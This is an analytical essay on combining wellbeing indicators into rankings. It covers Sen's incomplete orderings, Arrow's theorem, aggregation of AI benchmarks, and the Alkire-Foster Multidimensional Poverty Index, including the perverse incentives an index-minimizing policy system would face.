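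Amartya Sen, who helped lead the 2009 commission on measuring progress, has long defended incomplete rankings. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen separates tentative incompleteness, where more thought or information might settle the ranking, from assertive incompleteness, where no ranking exists. Neither has to prevent a decision. A best option is at least as good as every other, while a maximal option is one that no other option beats. In the old story, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them. The donkey has no best option, but both haystacks are maximal, and starving is not, since either haystack beats it.

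Sen's position explains why someone can choose A over C without believing that A is better. But Buridan's donkey loses little by picking the wrong haystack, while policies A and C differ by 0.55 in income and 0.40 in health. Calling both policies maximal is accurate, but it doesn't give the people who will live under the chosen policy a reason why it was chosen over the other.

The two economists disagree less than they seem to. Fleurbaey thinks a pluralist society cannot agree on a single index, because its members disagree about how to compare people's lives and how much priority to give to the worst off. He wants a separate index, with its own dashboard, for each reasonable school of thought, including egalitarians, libertarians, meritocrats and utilitarians. Each school then has a complete ranking, but the comparisons all the schools agree on form only a partial order, and Arrow's theorem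 limits how the rankings can be merged into one.

How much they would agree on is uncertain. The arithmetic and geometric means both rank A above D, C above B and B above D, which gives the same diagram as weights between a quarter and a half. If a third school uses the minimum score, the only ranking all three share is B above D, which already follows from dominance.

### A system that has to act

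For a single decision, Sen's rule is enough to keep a system from making a plainly foolish choice. Given all four policies, the system can pick A, B or C, but never D.

A series of decisions is harder. Suppose the government has policy B, and someone proposes A. The two are unranked, so the system may switch. A year later someone proposes D, which is unranked against A, so the system may switch again. Each switch was allowed, but the system has moved from B to D, which is worse than B on health, education and income. The designers can prevent this by having the system record every option it has turned down and reject any proposal that a recorded option dominates, but its choices then depend on the order in which proposals arrive.

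Many designers would prefer a more conservative rule, under which the system keeps the current policy unless an alternative dominates it. If the current policy is D, the system moves to B and stays there, since neither A nor C dominates B. Yet B is the only undominated policy that would not rank first under any set of weights. If the government had started with A or C, the system would have kept that policy.

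Fleurbaey's argument is strongest against this default. A system that starts at D and is offered only A and C will keep D, so in practice it ranks D above both. Yet A would raise health and education from 0.60 to 0.90, and nobody decided that this gain was worth less than the lost income. The default treats the existing policy as better whenever the indicators don't settle which policy is better, so the implied ranking changes whenever the existing policy does.

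When a dashboard has many indicators, keeping the current policy unless an alternative dominates it comes close to banning change. If the current policy is exactly average on eleven independent indicators, a random alternative has a 1 in 2,048 chance of dominating it. With 31 indicators, the chance is about 1 in 2 billion. Anyone could block a reform by adding an indicator that the reform makes slightly worse. Conditions can also change while a policy stays in place. If health is declining, the system should compare the alternatives with the health that the current policy will produce, not with today's figure.

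The default makes more sense when the system can ask for help. It could adopt improvements that dominate the current policy, and refer unranked choices to people while the current policy stays in place. If officials choose C over A and give health and education equal weight, their weight on income is at least 0.353, and the system can use that limit in later decisions instead of asking again. This treats the ranking as what Sen calls tentatively incomplete, and fills it in as people make real choices.

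How well this works depends mostly on how often the system has to ask officials to decide. It could settle many comparisons itself with three indicators that tend to rise together, but would refer nearly all of them with 31 that conflict. Officials who face thousands of referrals may start approving whatever the system lists first, and the order of the list would then settle the trade-offs that weights would otherwise have settled.

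## Impossibility theorems for ranking by several dimensions

Officials who don't want to decide thousands of unranked cases might look for a way to rank more of them from the indicators without using weights. An obvious method is to rank one policy above another if it is ahead on more dimensions. This requires no goalposts and no agreement on what a year of life is worth. For the four policies, it gives a consistent order of A, C, B, D, because A is ahead of every other policy on health and education, C is ahead of B and D on education and income, and B is ahead of D on everything.

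Now suppose someone proposes policy X, which has slightly better health and income than A but much worse education.

| Policy | Health | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| X | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A beats C on health and education, C beats X on education and income, and X beats A on health and income, so ranking each pair by which option wins on two of the three dimensions goes in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for elections in 1785.

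If a system compares two policies, keeps the winner and compares it with the next, the order of comparisons decides the result. Starting with A and C leads to X, starting with A and X leads to C, and starting with C and X leads to A. The system can even choose a policy that is worse than another on every dimension. For example, suppose policy Y scores 0.85 for health, 0.85 for education and 0.25 for income, all lower than A's scores. If the system compares A with X, then the winner with C, then that winner with Y, it chooses Y.

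With three random rankings of three policies, the chance of a cycle is only about 6%, but it grows quickly with more options and more indicators. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, put the chance that no option beats all the others at about one half for 11 options and 25 random rankings. An optimizer that compares thousands of options on a large dashboard will probably encounter cycles.

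### Arrow's theorem with dimensions as voters

In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns methods that combine several people's rankings of a set of options into one collective ranking. In a 1986 book, Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied it to decisions with several criteria. The mathematics stays the same if dimensions replace voters and policies replace candidates. The theorem has five conditions.

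| Condition | What it requires of a method for ranking policies |
|---|---|
| Universality | The method works whatever order the policies have on each dimension |
| Ordering | It ranks every pair of policies, allowing ties, and never goes in a circle |
| Unanimity | A policy that is ahead of another on every dimension ranks above it |
| Independence | The ranking of two policies depends only on which of them is ahead on each dimension |
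| No dictator | No single dimension settles every comparison between policies that differ on it |

If there are at least three policies and at least two dimensions, no method meets all five conditions. With only two policies, ranking them by the number of dimensions on which each does better meets all five.

The proof shows that the first four conditions make one dimension a dictator. Here, a group of dimensions *prevails* if a policy that is ahead on all of them ranks higher overall, even when it is behind on every other dimension.

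The first step shows that a group of dimensions that prevails for one pair of policies prevails for every pair. Suppose health and income prevail for policy *a* over policy *b*. Now add a third policy *c*, with scores that order the policies *a*, *b*, *c* on health and income but put *b* above both *a* and *c* on education. Then *a* ranks above *b* overall because health and income prevail, and *b* ranks above *c* by unanimity, so *a* must rank above *c*. Nothing was assumed about whether *a* or *c* has better education, and by independence *b*'s scores can't affect the comparison, so health and income also prevail for *a* over *c*. Repeating the argument covers all pairs.

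The second step uses the cycle above to shrink the group. X is ahead of A on both health and income, so if those two together prevail, X ranks above A. C is ahead of A only on income. If the method ranks C above A, income has prevailed alone. If it does not, then A ranks at least as high as C, and X, which ranks above A, must also rank above C. But X is ahead of C only on health, so health has prevailed alone. In either case one dimension has overruled the other two, and by the first step it does so for every pair. Unanimity guarantees that all the dimensions together prevail, and the same argument reduces any larger group until one dimension is left.

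### What familiar methods give up

Every method in use has to break at least one condition.

| Method | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Counting dimensions | Ordering, because the ranking can go in a circle |
| Dominance alone | Ordering, because it leaves pairs unranked |
| Adding up each policy's ranks | Independence, because other policies affect the result |
| A mean of scores with fixed goalposts, such as the HDI | Independence, because the size of each gap affects the result |
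| Health first, with other dimensions only to break ties | No dictator |

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed adding up ranks as a method for elections in the 18th century. The option with the lowest total wins. The totals are 5 for policy A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so the system chooses A. Suppose someone then adds two policies, one scoring 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50 and the other 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Both are worse than B on every dimension, but both beat A on income, so A drops two places in the income ranking. The totals become 7 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, and the system switches to C.

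Bouyssou and colleagues think this dependence on which other options are included matters more for decisions than for elections, because the list of candidates is usually given, while analysts develop the list of options as they work. An optimizer generates its own options, so under Borda's method its choice would depend on which bad options it happened to generate.

Relaxing the ordering condition helps only to a limited extent. A designer could treat every pair that dominance leaves unranked as a tie, and accept that ties don't carry over. For example, A ties with both B and D, even though B beats D. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that any method that keeps Arrow's other conditions but allows such ties gives some group of dimensions joint control over the ranking and each dimension in it a veto. Under dominance the group contains every dimension, which is why a single extra indicator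 could block a reform in the previous section. A smaller group would rank more pairs, but the method would ignore all other dimensions whenever the group agreed.

### Using more than rankings

Arrow's independence condition prevents a method from considering other options when it compares two policies, which sounds reasonable. It also prevents the method from considering how far apart the two policies are on a dimension, which is much harder to accept. In the cycle, X beats A because it leads on two dimensions and trails on only one, even though each lead is 0.05 and the deficit is 0.35. On the HDI's scales, the lead in health is about three years of life, while the deficit in education is about five years of schooling for adults and six for children.

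According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow excluded the size of gaps because he thought there was no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, even if each person's could be measured. That reason is weaker for indicators, because years and dollars are public quantities and a government can decide how to compare them. The most common way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is therefore to use the scores themselves.

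But sizes help only if they can be compared across dimensions. Changing the units, such as from years to months, should not change a ranking. Which formulas pass this test depends on which changes of units are legitimate. The table assumes that the method still ranks all options without cycles, respects unanimity and ignores other options when comparing two.

| Changes that must not affect the ranking | What passes |
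|---|---|
| Any change that preserves order, made separately for each dimension | Only rules with a dictator |
| A new zero and a new unit, chosen separately for each dimension | Only rules with a dictator |
| A new unit for each dimension, with zeros fixed | A weighted geometric mean |
| A new zero for each dimension, with one shared unit | A weighted arithmetic mean |
| One new unit shared by all dimensions, with zeros fixed | Any generalized mean, among others |
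| The same order-preserving change for all dimensions | The minimum, among others |

The second row, which goes back to Amartya Sen, shows that measuring gaps within each dimension is not enough to avoid Arrow's result. If each dimension has its own arbitrary zero and unit, nobody can say whether a gap in health is larger than a gap in income, so the result still holds.

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, studied which indices pass such tests. Environmental indicators often have a *ratio scale*, where zero is fixed by nature but the unit is arbitrary, as with tonnes of a pollutant. If every indicator has a ratio scale and their units are not comparable, the index has to be a geometric mean to pass. Ebert and Welsch (2003) had already warned, in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, that many environmental indicators in use can give contradictory assessments.

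Suppose people in a northern region live 80 years on $10,000 each, and people in a southern region live 60 years on $20,000 each. Adding years to income in thousands of dollars gives 90 for the north and 80 for the south. Adding years to income in dollars gives 10,080 and 20,060, so the order reverses. Multiplying years by income puts the south ahead in both units, with 800 and 1,200 in thousands of dollars, or 800,000 and 1,200,000 in dollars.

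If changing the indicators' units must not change the ranking, a continuous index has to rank by a weighted geometric mean. Changing an indicator's unit multiplies its values by a constant, which adds a constant to their logarithms. Adding a different constant to each indicator's logarithm must therefore leave the ranking unchanged, so the exchange rate between any two logarithms must be the same everywhere. A continuous index with constant exchange rates ranks by a weighted sum of the logarithms, which is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean.

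This seems to support UNDP's change of formula in 2010, and *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists robustness to rescaling among the advantages of a geometric mean, with the HDI as its example. But the support is limited, because UNDP subtracts 20 years from life expectancy before it multiplies, so the result is independent of units only if we accept 20 years as the true zero of health. The theorem also leaves the weights open, so a country could give health an exponent of 0.1 or 0.8 and pass the same test.

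An index can pass the test and still make trade-offs that aren't sensible. The HDI, which uses a geometric mean, values a year of life in South Sudan at $35. If a designer has evidence about what people would give up for longer lives, they can compare the units directly, and the reason for insisting on a geometric mean no longer applies.

Real dashboards are even harder to aggregate because they mix types of measure. Greenhouse gas emissions have a natural zero, but life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale arguably doesn't, and self-rated health answers such as "good" and "very good" may support only a ranking. To combine these measures, designers have to add comparisons that the data don't contain. Normalization adds one when it treats a 0.10 rise in the health score and a 0.10 rise in the life satisfaction score as equal gains.

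### When people value different things

The theorems so far treat each country as a single unit with several dimensions. Other theorems deal with people who lead different lives and disagree about what makes a life good. Many governments would like an AI system to help the worst off first, which requires the system to identify them.

Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found a deep conflict between two principles that seem safe. The first is that a person with better health and more income than another is better off. The second is that if someone cares more about health than about income, a comparison of two lives that person might lead should reflect that.

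Let Ana care more about health and Ben more about income. Each pair of numbers gives health first and income second.

| Better off | Worse off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana with 0.79, 0.39 | Ana with 0.40, 0.80 | Ana's own values |
| Ana with 0.40, 0.80 | Ben with 0.39, 0.79 | More of both |
| Ben with 0.39, 0.79 | Ben with 0.80, 0.40 | Ben's own values |
| Ben with 0.80, 0.40 | Ana with 0.79, 0.39 | More of both |

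The last row leads back to the first, so Ana would be better off than herself. The argument also assumes that tiny losses don't reverse a clear preference. If Ana prefers a life at 0.80 and 0.40 to one at 0.40 and 0.80, she should still prefer the first life if both of its values fall by 0.01.

Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, showed that this pattern arises whenever some features always count in the same direction and another factor determines how to trade them off. One of their examples, which they credit to Hare, is a car buyer who cares more about comfort when comparing Mercedes and more about style when comparing Bentleys. The buyer always prefers a car that is better on both, but can still prefer one car to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

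John Rawls's theory of justice measures people's advantage by an index of goods such as income and opportunities. Such an index generally conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, which says that a change is an improvement if everyone affected prefers it. To address this problem, Sen proposed an "intersection approach", which compares people only when every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer, much as the previous section did with ranges of weights. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, showed that this approach doesn't solve the problem. The table above suggests why, since it compares Ana with Ben only when one of them has more of both goods, and all positive weights agree on those cases.

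Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) reached a similar result for redistribution in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*. They combined the Pareto principle with a very modest egalitarian one. Under the egalitarian principle, if one person has more of everything than another, moving some of each good to the poorer person without reversing their positions does not make things worse. Suppose a system allocates health care and income. Ana values her share at her income plus three times her care, and Ben values his at his care plus three times his income.

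| Allocation | Ana's care and income | Ben's care and income | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| Q | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.58 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| R | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| S | 0.58, 0.26 | 0.62, 0.54 | 2.00 | 2.24 |

Ana and Ben both prefer Q to P, so the system moves from P to Q. In Q, Ana has more of both goods than Ben, so the system equalizes their shares and arrives at R. Both prefer S to R, so it moves to S. In S, Ben has more of both goods, so the system equalizes their shares again and returns to P. It has followed two principles that most people would endorse, only to end up back at P, and has presumably used resources along the way.

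The conflict disappears if everyone has the same preferences, but it returns if even two people differ. Fleurbaey and Trannoy showed that the cycle can occur among allocations that are very close together, so making changes in small steps doesn't avoid it. With only two people, the cycle requires a change in the total amounts (P and S contain more care, Q and R more income), but with three or more it can occur even when the totals are fixed.

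Equivalent income resolves this conflict by keeping each person's own trade-offs and giving up dominance between people. In the earlier example, someone with 50,000 euros and a health score of 70 had an equivalent income of 20,000 euros. Someone with 45,000 euros and a score of 60 who would pay only 500 euros per point of health, instead of 1,000, has an equivalent income of 25,000 euros. The second person has less money and worse health, but counts as better off because poor health bothers them less. Many people will find that hard to accept, especially if the second person has just got used to being ill.

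An index with the same weights for everyone has the opposite fault, since it can recommend a change that every affected person would reject. Such a recommendation may sometimes be right. Fleurbaey and Trannoy give the example of a black market in kidneys, which reveals what poor people would accept for a kidney and what rich people would pay. Few people would want a public decision to rest on those preferences. Fleurbaey and Trannoy also accept that it can be reasonable to compare goods directly when information about preferences is unreliable.

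### AI benchmarks as elections

AI developers face the same aggregation problem when they rank language models. A benchmark is a set of tests, and large ones contain dozens of tasks, with different models doing well on different tasks. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, objected to the usual practice of averaging scores and proposed voting rules instead. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied Arrow's theorem to such rules, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates.

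Several benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across all tasks. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models are compared on nine tasks, and the first two tie with ten wins each. When a fourth model is added, the first three keep their order on every task, but the second now has 19 wins and the first only 16. As with Borda's method, adding a losing model can decide which of the others ranks first.

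They then measured how much this matters in 18 real benchmarks. For the eleven that use win rates, they ranked only the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models that would disturb that ranking most if added. In more than half of the benchmarks, this could move some top model by at least half the length of the list. For the seven that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This preserves the order of the models on each task but shrinks the gaps between their scores.

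In both groups, the more the model rankings differed across tasks, the more the overall ranking could change. The correlation between these differences and the number of model pairs that swapped places was 0.96 for averaged scores and 0.61 for win rates. SuperGLUE was fairly stable because its tasks mostly rank models similarly. The Open LLM leaderboard had very diverse tasks, and more than half of its model pairs could swap.

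The test for averaged scores is severe because shrinking the gaps on a task has the same effect as cutting its weight, in some cases by 99%. Anyone with a good reason for the original weights would consider that change relevant. Still, wellbeing dashboards are diverse on purpose, so an index built from one probably depends heavily on its weights too.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked at benchmarks that measure several qualities of each model. They found a cycle among three older models on a test of formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

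They were mainly interested in when cycles don't occur, which amounts to giving up universality. One sufficient condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure has a single best point and falls off on either side, as might happen if small models are fast and large ones accurate. With an odd number of measures, counting how many favor each model in a pair then always gives a consistent ranking. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 41% of the combinations of models and measures that they tried. Counting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

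Those figures are less encouraging for wellbeing than they look. Most of the comparisons involved only three to five models, and four of the measures were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy. Rankings based on three accuracy measures had no cycles, but the share of consistent rankings fell to 81% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. Counting is thus most reliable when the indicators measure nearly the same thing and so have little conflict between them.

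When there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for an option that beats every other option. If none exists, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. This works well for some data. Of 80 datasets in another collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set. But for the policies in this section, the shortlist contains all five (A, B, C, D and X). Even D is included, because it beats X on education and income. A system should at least remove dominated options first.

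Breaking one of Arrow's conditions can also make a ranking harder to cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to add to a model's training data to rank it first. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 22 tasks under win rate, 13 under the average score and 12 when models were compared by counting tasks. Win rate, which violates independence, was the hardest of the rules to cheat by this measure.

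### What the theorems leave open

Arrow's theorem shows only that certain demands on a method for combining criteria can't all be met at once. Bouyssou and colleagues argue that a designer can still have good reasons to drop one of those demands. They therefore think it too radical to conclude from the theorem that any attempt to combine criteria is doomed, as some people have, including a critic who replied in 1982 to an article about plans to extend the Paris metro.

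They also point out that dimensions differ from voters. In an election, the only preferences the result can reflect are the voters' own. A government choosing a policy can have preferences about the options as a whole, and may be sure that it prefers C to B even if it hesitates between A and C. Analysts can use the comparisons it is sure of to set the weights used in the other comparisons. Some of Arrow's conditions also matter less when no voters are involved. A dictator is intolerable in an election because the other voters have a right to be heard. That objection doesn't apply to dimensions such as education, so a government could reasonably decide that preventing deaths comes before everything else.

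The theorems rule out a neutral formula, one that turns indicators into a complete ranking without anyone deciding how the units compare, which options belong on the list or whose values count. UNDP can't defend the geometric mean as the correct way to combine three numbers, and neither can a company that builds it into an AI system. Either could defend it by arguing that equal percentage losses in health, education and income are equally bad, and by showing what follows for a country like South Sudan. That argument may fail, but it is about wellbeing, and people who know nothing about social choice theory can take part in it.

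## Counting deprivations with two cutoffs

Averages can hide whether the same people are badly off in several ways, as the JRC's example of equivalent incomes in two societies showed. The two societies below each have two people, scored from 0 to 1 on health and education.

| | First person (health, education) | Second person (health, education) | Average health | Average education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
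| Society 1 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Society 2 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A dashboard of averages looks the same for both societies. Adding a measure of inequality for each indicator wouldn't distinguish them, because in both societies one person scores 0.90 for health and the other 0.30, and the same is true for education. The societies differ in their *joint distribution*, meaning which levels of health and education occur together in the same person. In Society 1, one person scores 0.90 on both indicators and the other scores 0.30 on both.

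UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI misses this difference too. For each dimension, UNDP measures inequality as 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean across people, and reduces the dimension's score by that fraction. It then takes the geometric mean of the three reduced scores. This lowers Nepal's HDI from 0.622 to 0.437, with education showing the most inequality. The same calculation lowers each dimension in the table from 0.60 to 0.52, so both societies get 0.52. A 10% rise in someone's health score also counts the same whether that person is well educated or never went to school. UNDP acknowledges that the index doesn't capture overlapping inequalities, which would require all the data on each person to come from a single survey. Many countries don't have such data.

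The information disappears because UNDP combines people within each dimension before it combines the dimensions. Its Gender Inequality Index reverses the order. It takes the geometric mean of several indicators for women and for men separately, and then the harmonic mean of the two results. The same steps would give Society 1 a score of 0.45 and Society 2 a score of 0.52.

### The Alkire-Foster method

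*Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) sets out a method that also starts with each person, but counts what people lack instead of averaging what they have. The method uses two kinds of cutoff.

1. Set a *deprivation cutoff* for each indicator, such as six years of schooling. Anyone below it is deprived in that indicator.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. A person's deprivation score is the total weight of the indicators in which they are deprived.
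3. Set a *poverty cutoff*. Anyone whose score is at or above it counts as poor. Replace everyone else's score with 0.
4. Calculate the headcount *H*, the share of the population that is poor.
5. Calculate the intensity *A*, the average deprivation score of the poor.
6. Multiply the two to get the index, *M*₀ = *H* × *A*.

*M*₀ is also the sum of poor people's scores divided by the number of people in the whole population. In the example below, four people lack 3, 2, 1 and 0 of four equally weighted items, and the poverty cutoff is one half.

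| Items lacking | Deprivation score | Poor? | Score counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

Half the people are poor, so *H* is 0.5. Their average score is 0.625, so *M*₀ is 0.3125. The headcount alone would not change if the person lacking three items lost the fourth as well, which is the main reason for multiplying it by the intensity.

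If the poverty cutoff is low enough, a single deprivation makes someone poor. Alkire and Foster call this the union approach, and warn that with many indicators it can label most of a population as poor. At the other extreme, the intersection approach counts people as poor only if they are deprived on every indicator, so it misses someone who is deprived on all of them except health. The method allows any cutoff in between.

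The method uses only which side of each cutoff a person is on, so it works with indicators whose values can only be ranked, such as types of toilet. Measuring schooling in months or on a logarithmic scale does not change the result if the designers convert the cutoff too. The method therefore needs no goalposts, but the designers still make value judgements about how dimensions compare when they choose the weights and cutoffs.

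A system that minimized *M*₀ would also need much more data than the four-policy example provides, because it would have to predict what each household would lack under each policy.

### The Global Multidimensional Poverty Index

UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre that Alkire directs, have used this method since 2010 to publish the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI). It has ten indicators and gives equal weight to health, education and standard of living.

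| Indicator | Everyone in the household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Any member with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Child mortality | A child has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Years of schooling | No member who is old enough has completed six years | 1/6 |
| School attendance | Any child who should be in school, up to class eight, is not | 1/6 |
| Electricity | There is none | 1/18 |
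| Sanitation | The toilet is inadequate or shared with other households | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | The source is unsafe or at least 30 minutes away, there and back | 1/18 |
| Housing | The floor, walls or roof are of inadequate materials | 1/18 |
| Cooking fuel | It is dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Assets | There is no car or truck, and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, phone and bicycle | 1/18 |

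The poverty cutoff is a deprivation score of one third. A household reaches it with two of the health and education deprivations, one of those and three of the six standard-of-living deprivations, or all six standard-of-living deprivations. In a made-up UNDP example, a household has lost a child and cooks with solid fuel. Its score is 22.2%, so it isn't counted as poor, but UNDP would class it as vulnerable because its score is between a fifth and a third. People with scores of at least one half are in severe poverty.

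UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025), a table of results by country, lists 27.8% of people in Vanuatu as poor, with an average deprivation score of 42.1%. Multiplying these gives an MPI of 0.117. Another 26.5% of the population was vulnerable to poverty. A system that minimized Vanuatu's MPI would have no reason to help this group except to keep them from becoming poor.

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (October 2026) put the number of poor people at 1.2 billion, or 18.9% of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries it covers. More than half of the poor were children. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4% of people were poor.

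The number of poor people rose for the first time since the index began, by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, according to the accompanying UNDP press release, *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). But 15.8 million of that increase came from new population estimates for 95 countries that had no new survey, and so no new information about how households were doing. The rest reflects changes in poverty rates, demographic shifts and differences in which indicators the surveys covered. Only 13 countries had new poverty estimates, and in two of these, Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell while the number rose. Whether an AI system succeeded there would have depended on whether it was rewarded for reducing the share or the number.

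### What a system would do to lower the index

Suppose a system has to minimize *M*₀ in the four-person example. The table shows several changes it could make.

| Change | *H* | *A* | *M*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| Give an item to the person lacking three | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.2500 |
| Give an item to the person lacking two | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Give an item to the person lacking one | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
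| Take an item from the person lacking three and give it to the person lacking two | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.2500 |

If the system has one item to give, it gives it to the person who lacks two. That person no longer meets the poverty cutoff, so their remaining deprivation stops counting too. Helping the person who lacks three lowers the index half as much, and helping the person who lacks one doesn't lower it at all.

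The last row is harder to defend. The system takes an item from the poorest person, leaving them with nothing, and the index improves because someone else leaves poverty. The index would improve more if the system took the item from the person who has all four, since losing one would not affect *M*₀, but the system will make the first transfer if it is the only one possible.

If the system has three new items, it can give two to the person lacking three and one to the person lacking two. This brings *M*₀ to zero, but three of the original six deprivations remain, one each for three people, and the system has no reason to remove them.

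The jump at the poverty cutoff is larger in the global MPI because each standard-of-living indicator has such a small weight. For a household exactly at the cutoff, an electricity connection lowers each member's counted score from one third to zero. For a household with a score of one half, the same connection lowers each member's counted score by only one eighteenth. A system with a limited budget for power lines would therefore value the first household's connection six times as much as the second's.

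The rules for households create further jumps in the index. If two children in a household are undernourished, feeding only one of them doesn't change the index, so a system optimizing it would favor households with one undernourished child. But a single member with six years of schooling removes the schooling deprivation for the whole household. The index is also based on the number of people, so a household of seven counts for more than a household of four.

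Deprivations can make each other worse, as when a hungry child does badly at school. If this starts to happen at a particular score, moving a household below that score may be worth more than a similar improvement elsewhere. To justify the cutoff, it would have to start at a score of one third, calculated with weights of 1/6 and 1/18. UNDP also uses cutoffs of one fifth and one half, which suggests that one third is a convenient place to divide a range of hardship.

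### Rewarding smaller improvements

A deprivation cutoff also hides progress within an indicator. The MPI treats adults as undernourished if their body mass index is below 18.5. An adult who goes from 15 to 18.4 is much better fed, but the index doesn't change. A further rise to 18.5 can remove a deprivation with a weight of one sixth. Schooling has the same problem, because the index treats five years of school the same as none.

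Alkire and Foster offer two variants that measure depth. Each starts with the gap between a deprived person's level and the cutoff:

gap = (cutoff − level) / cutoff

*M*₁ counts each deprivation by its gap instead of as 1, and *M*₂ counts it by the square of the gap. With a cutoff of six years, someone with no schooling has a gap of 1, and each year of school reduces it by one sixth. Under *M*₁, every year before the sixth counts equally as long as the person remains poor. Under *M*₂, the first year reduces the squared gap by 11/36 and the last by 1/36, so a system would strongly favour the people with the least schooling.

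Both variants need indicators whose gaps have a meaningful size, such as years of schooling. Types of toilet don't meet this requirement, and body mass index is doubtful because nobody alive has an index near zero. Both variants also keep the jump at the poverty cutoff, because a person's remaining deprivations stop counting once they are no longer poor.

In the four-person example, lowering the poverty cutoff to one quarter removes that jump. *M*₀ starts at 0.375, and each item given to anyone who lacks it lowers the index by 0.0625. The system no longer has a reason to pass over the poorest person, but it has no reason to favour them either. The index also stops measuring overlap, because when every deprivation counts, *M*₀ is the weighted average of the shares of people who lack each item. An ordinary dashboard can supply those shares.

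If a score below 0.50 counts as a deprivation and one deprivation is enough to make someone poor, *M*₀ is 0.5 in both of the societies at the start of this section. If it takes two deprivations, *M*₀ is still 0.5 in Society 1 but zero in Society 2. So the jump that gives a system bad incentives is also the only part of *M*₀ that makes it sensitive to overlap between deprivations.

A designer can get both properties by leaving out the poverty cutoff and averaging the squares of people's deprivation scores. Society 1 then scores 0.50 and Society 2 scores 0.25. In the four-person example, giving an item to the person who lacks three lowers the average by 0.078, compared with 0.047 for the person who lacks two and 0.016 for the person who lacks one. Officials might dislike this version because it has no headcount to announce. It also can't be divided cleanly into a contribution from each indicator,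 because the amount that lacking electricity adds, for example, depends on what else the household lacks. Those are good reasons to prefer *M*₀ in a published report, but they matter much less when a system uses the number to choose between policies.

Squaring still treats every combination of equally weighted deprivations alike. Lacking both clean water and a toilet may be far worse than lacking clean water and a phone, because untreated waste can contaminate the water. Permanyer and Riffe object in *Multidimensional poverty measurement* that simple counting can't account for such interactions when identifying the poor. Designers could add a term for each combination that matters, but ten indicators already make 45 pairs.

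### Adding apples and oranges

Martin Ravallion, who also criticized the trade-offs in the HDI, objected to the MPI as soon as it came out. He argued that the method forces analysts to use worse data (Ravallion 2010, *Guest Blog*). All ten indicators have to come from the same survey of the same households, even when another survey measures one of them better. He also expected the index to respond poorly to recessions and recoveries.

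Ravallion's deeper objection was that the MPI adds up "apples and oranges" without a relative price for them. Under certain conditions, market prices can serve as weights for the things a household buys, but no comparable theory supplies the weights for an MPI. The index gives a child's death the same weight as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning almost none of the listed assets combined. Ravallion thought that governments sometimes have to make such judgements, but should make them openly and for a particular country, not bury them in an index. He would measure consumption poverty with the best data available and look at the other dimensions separately.

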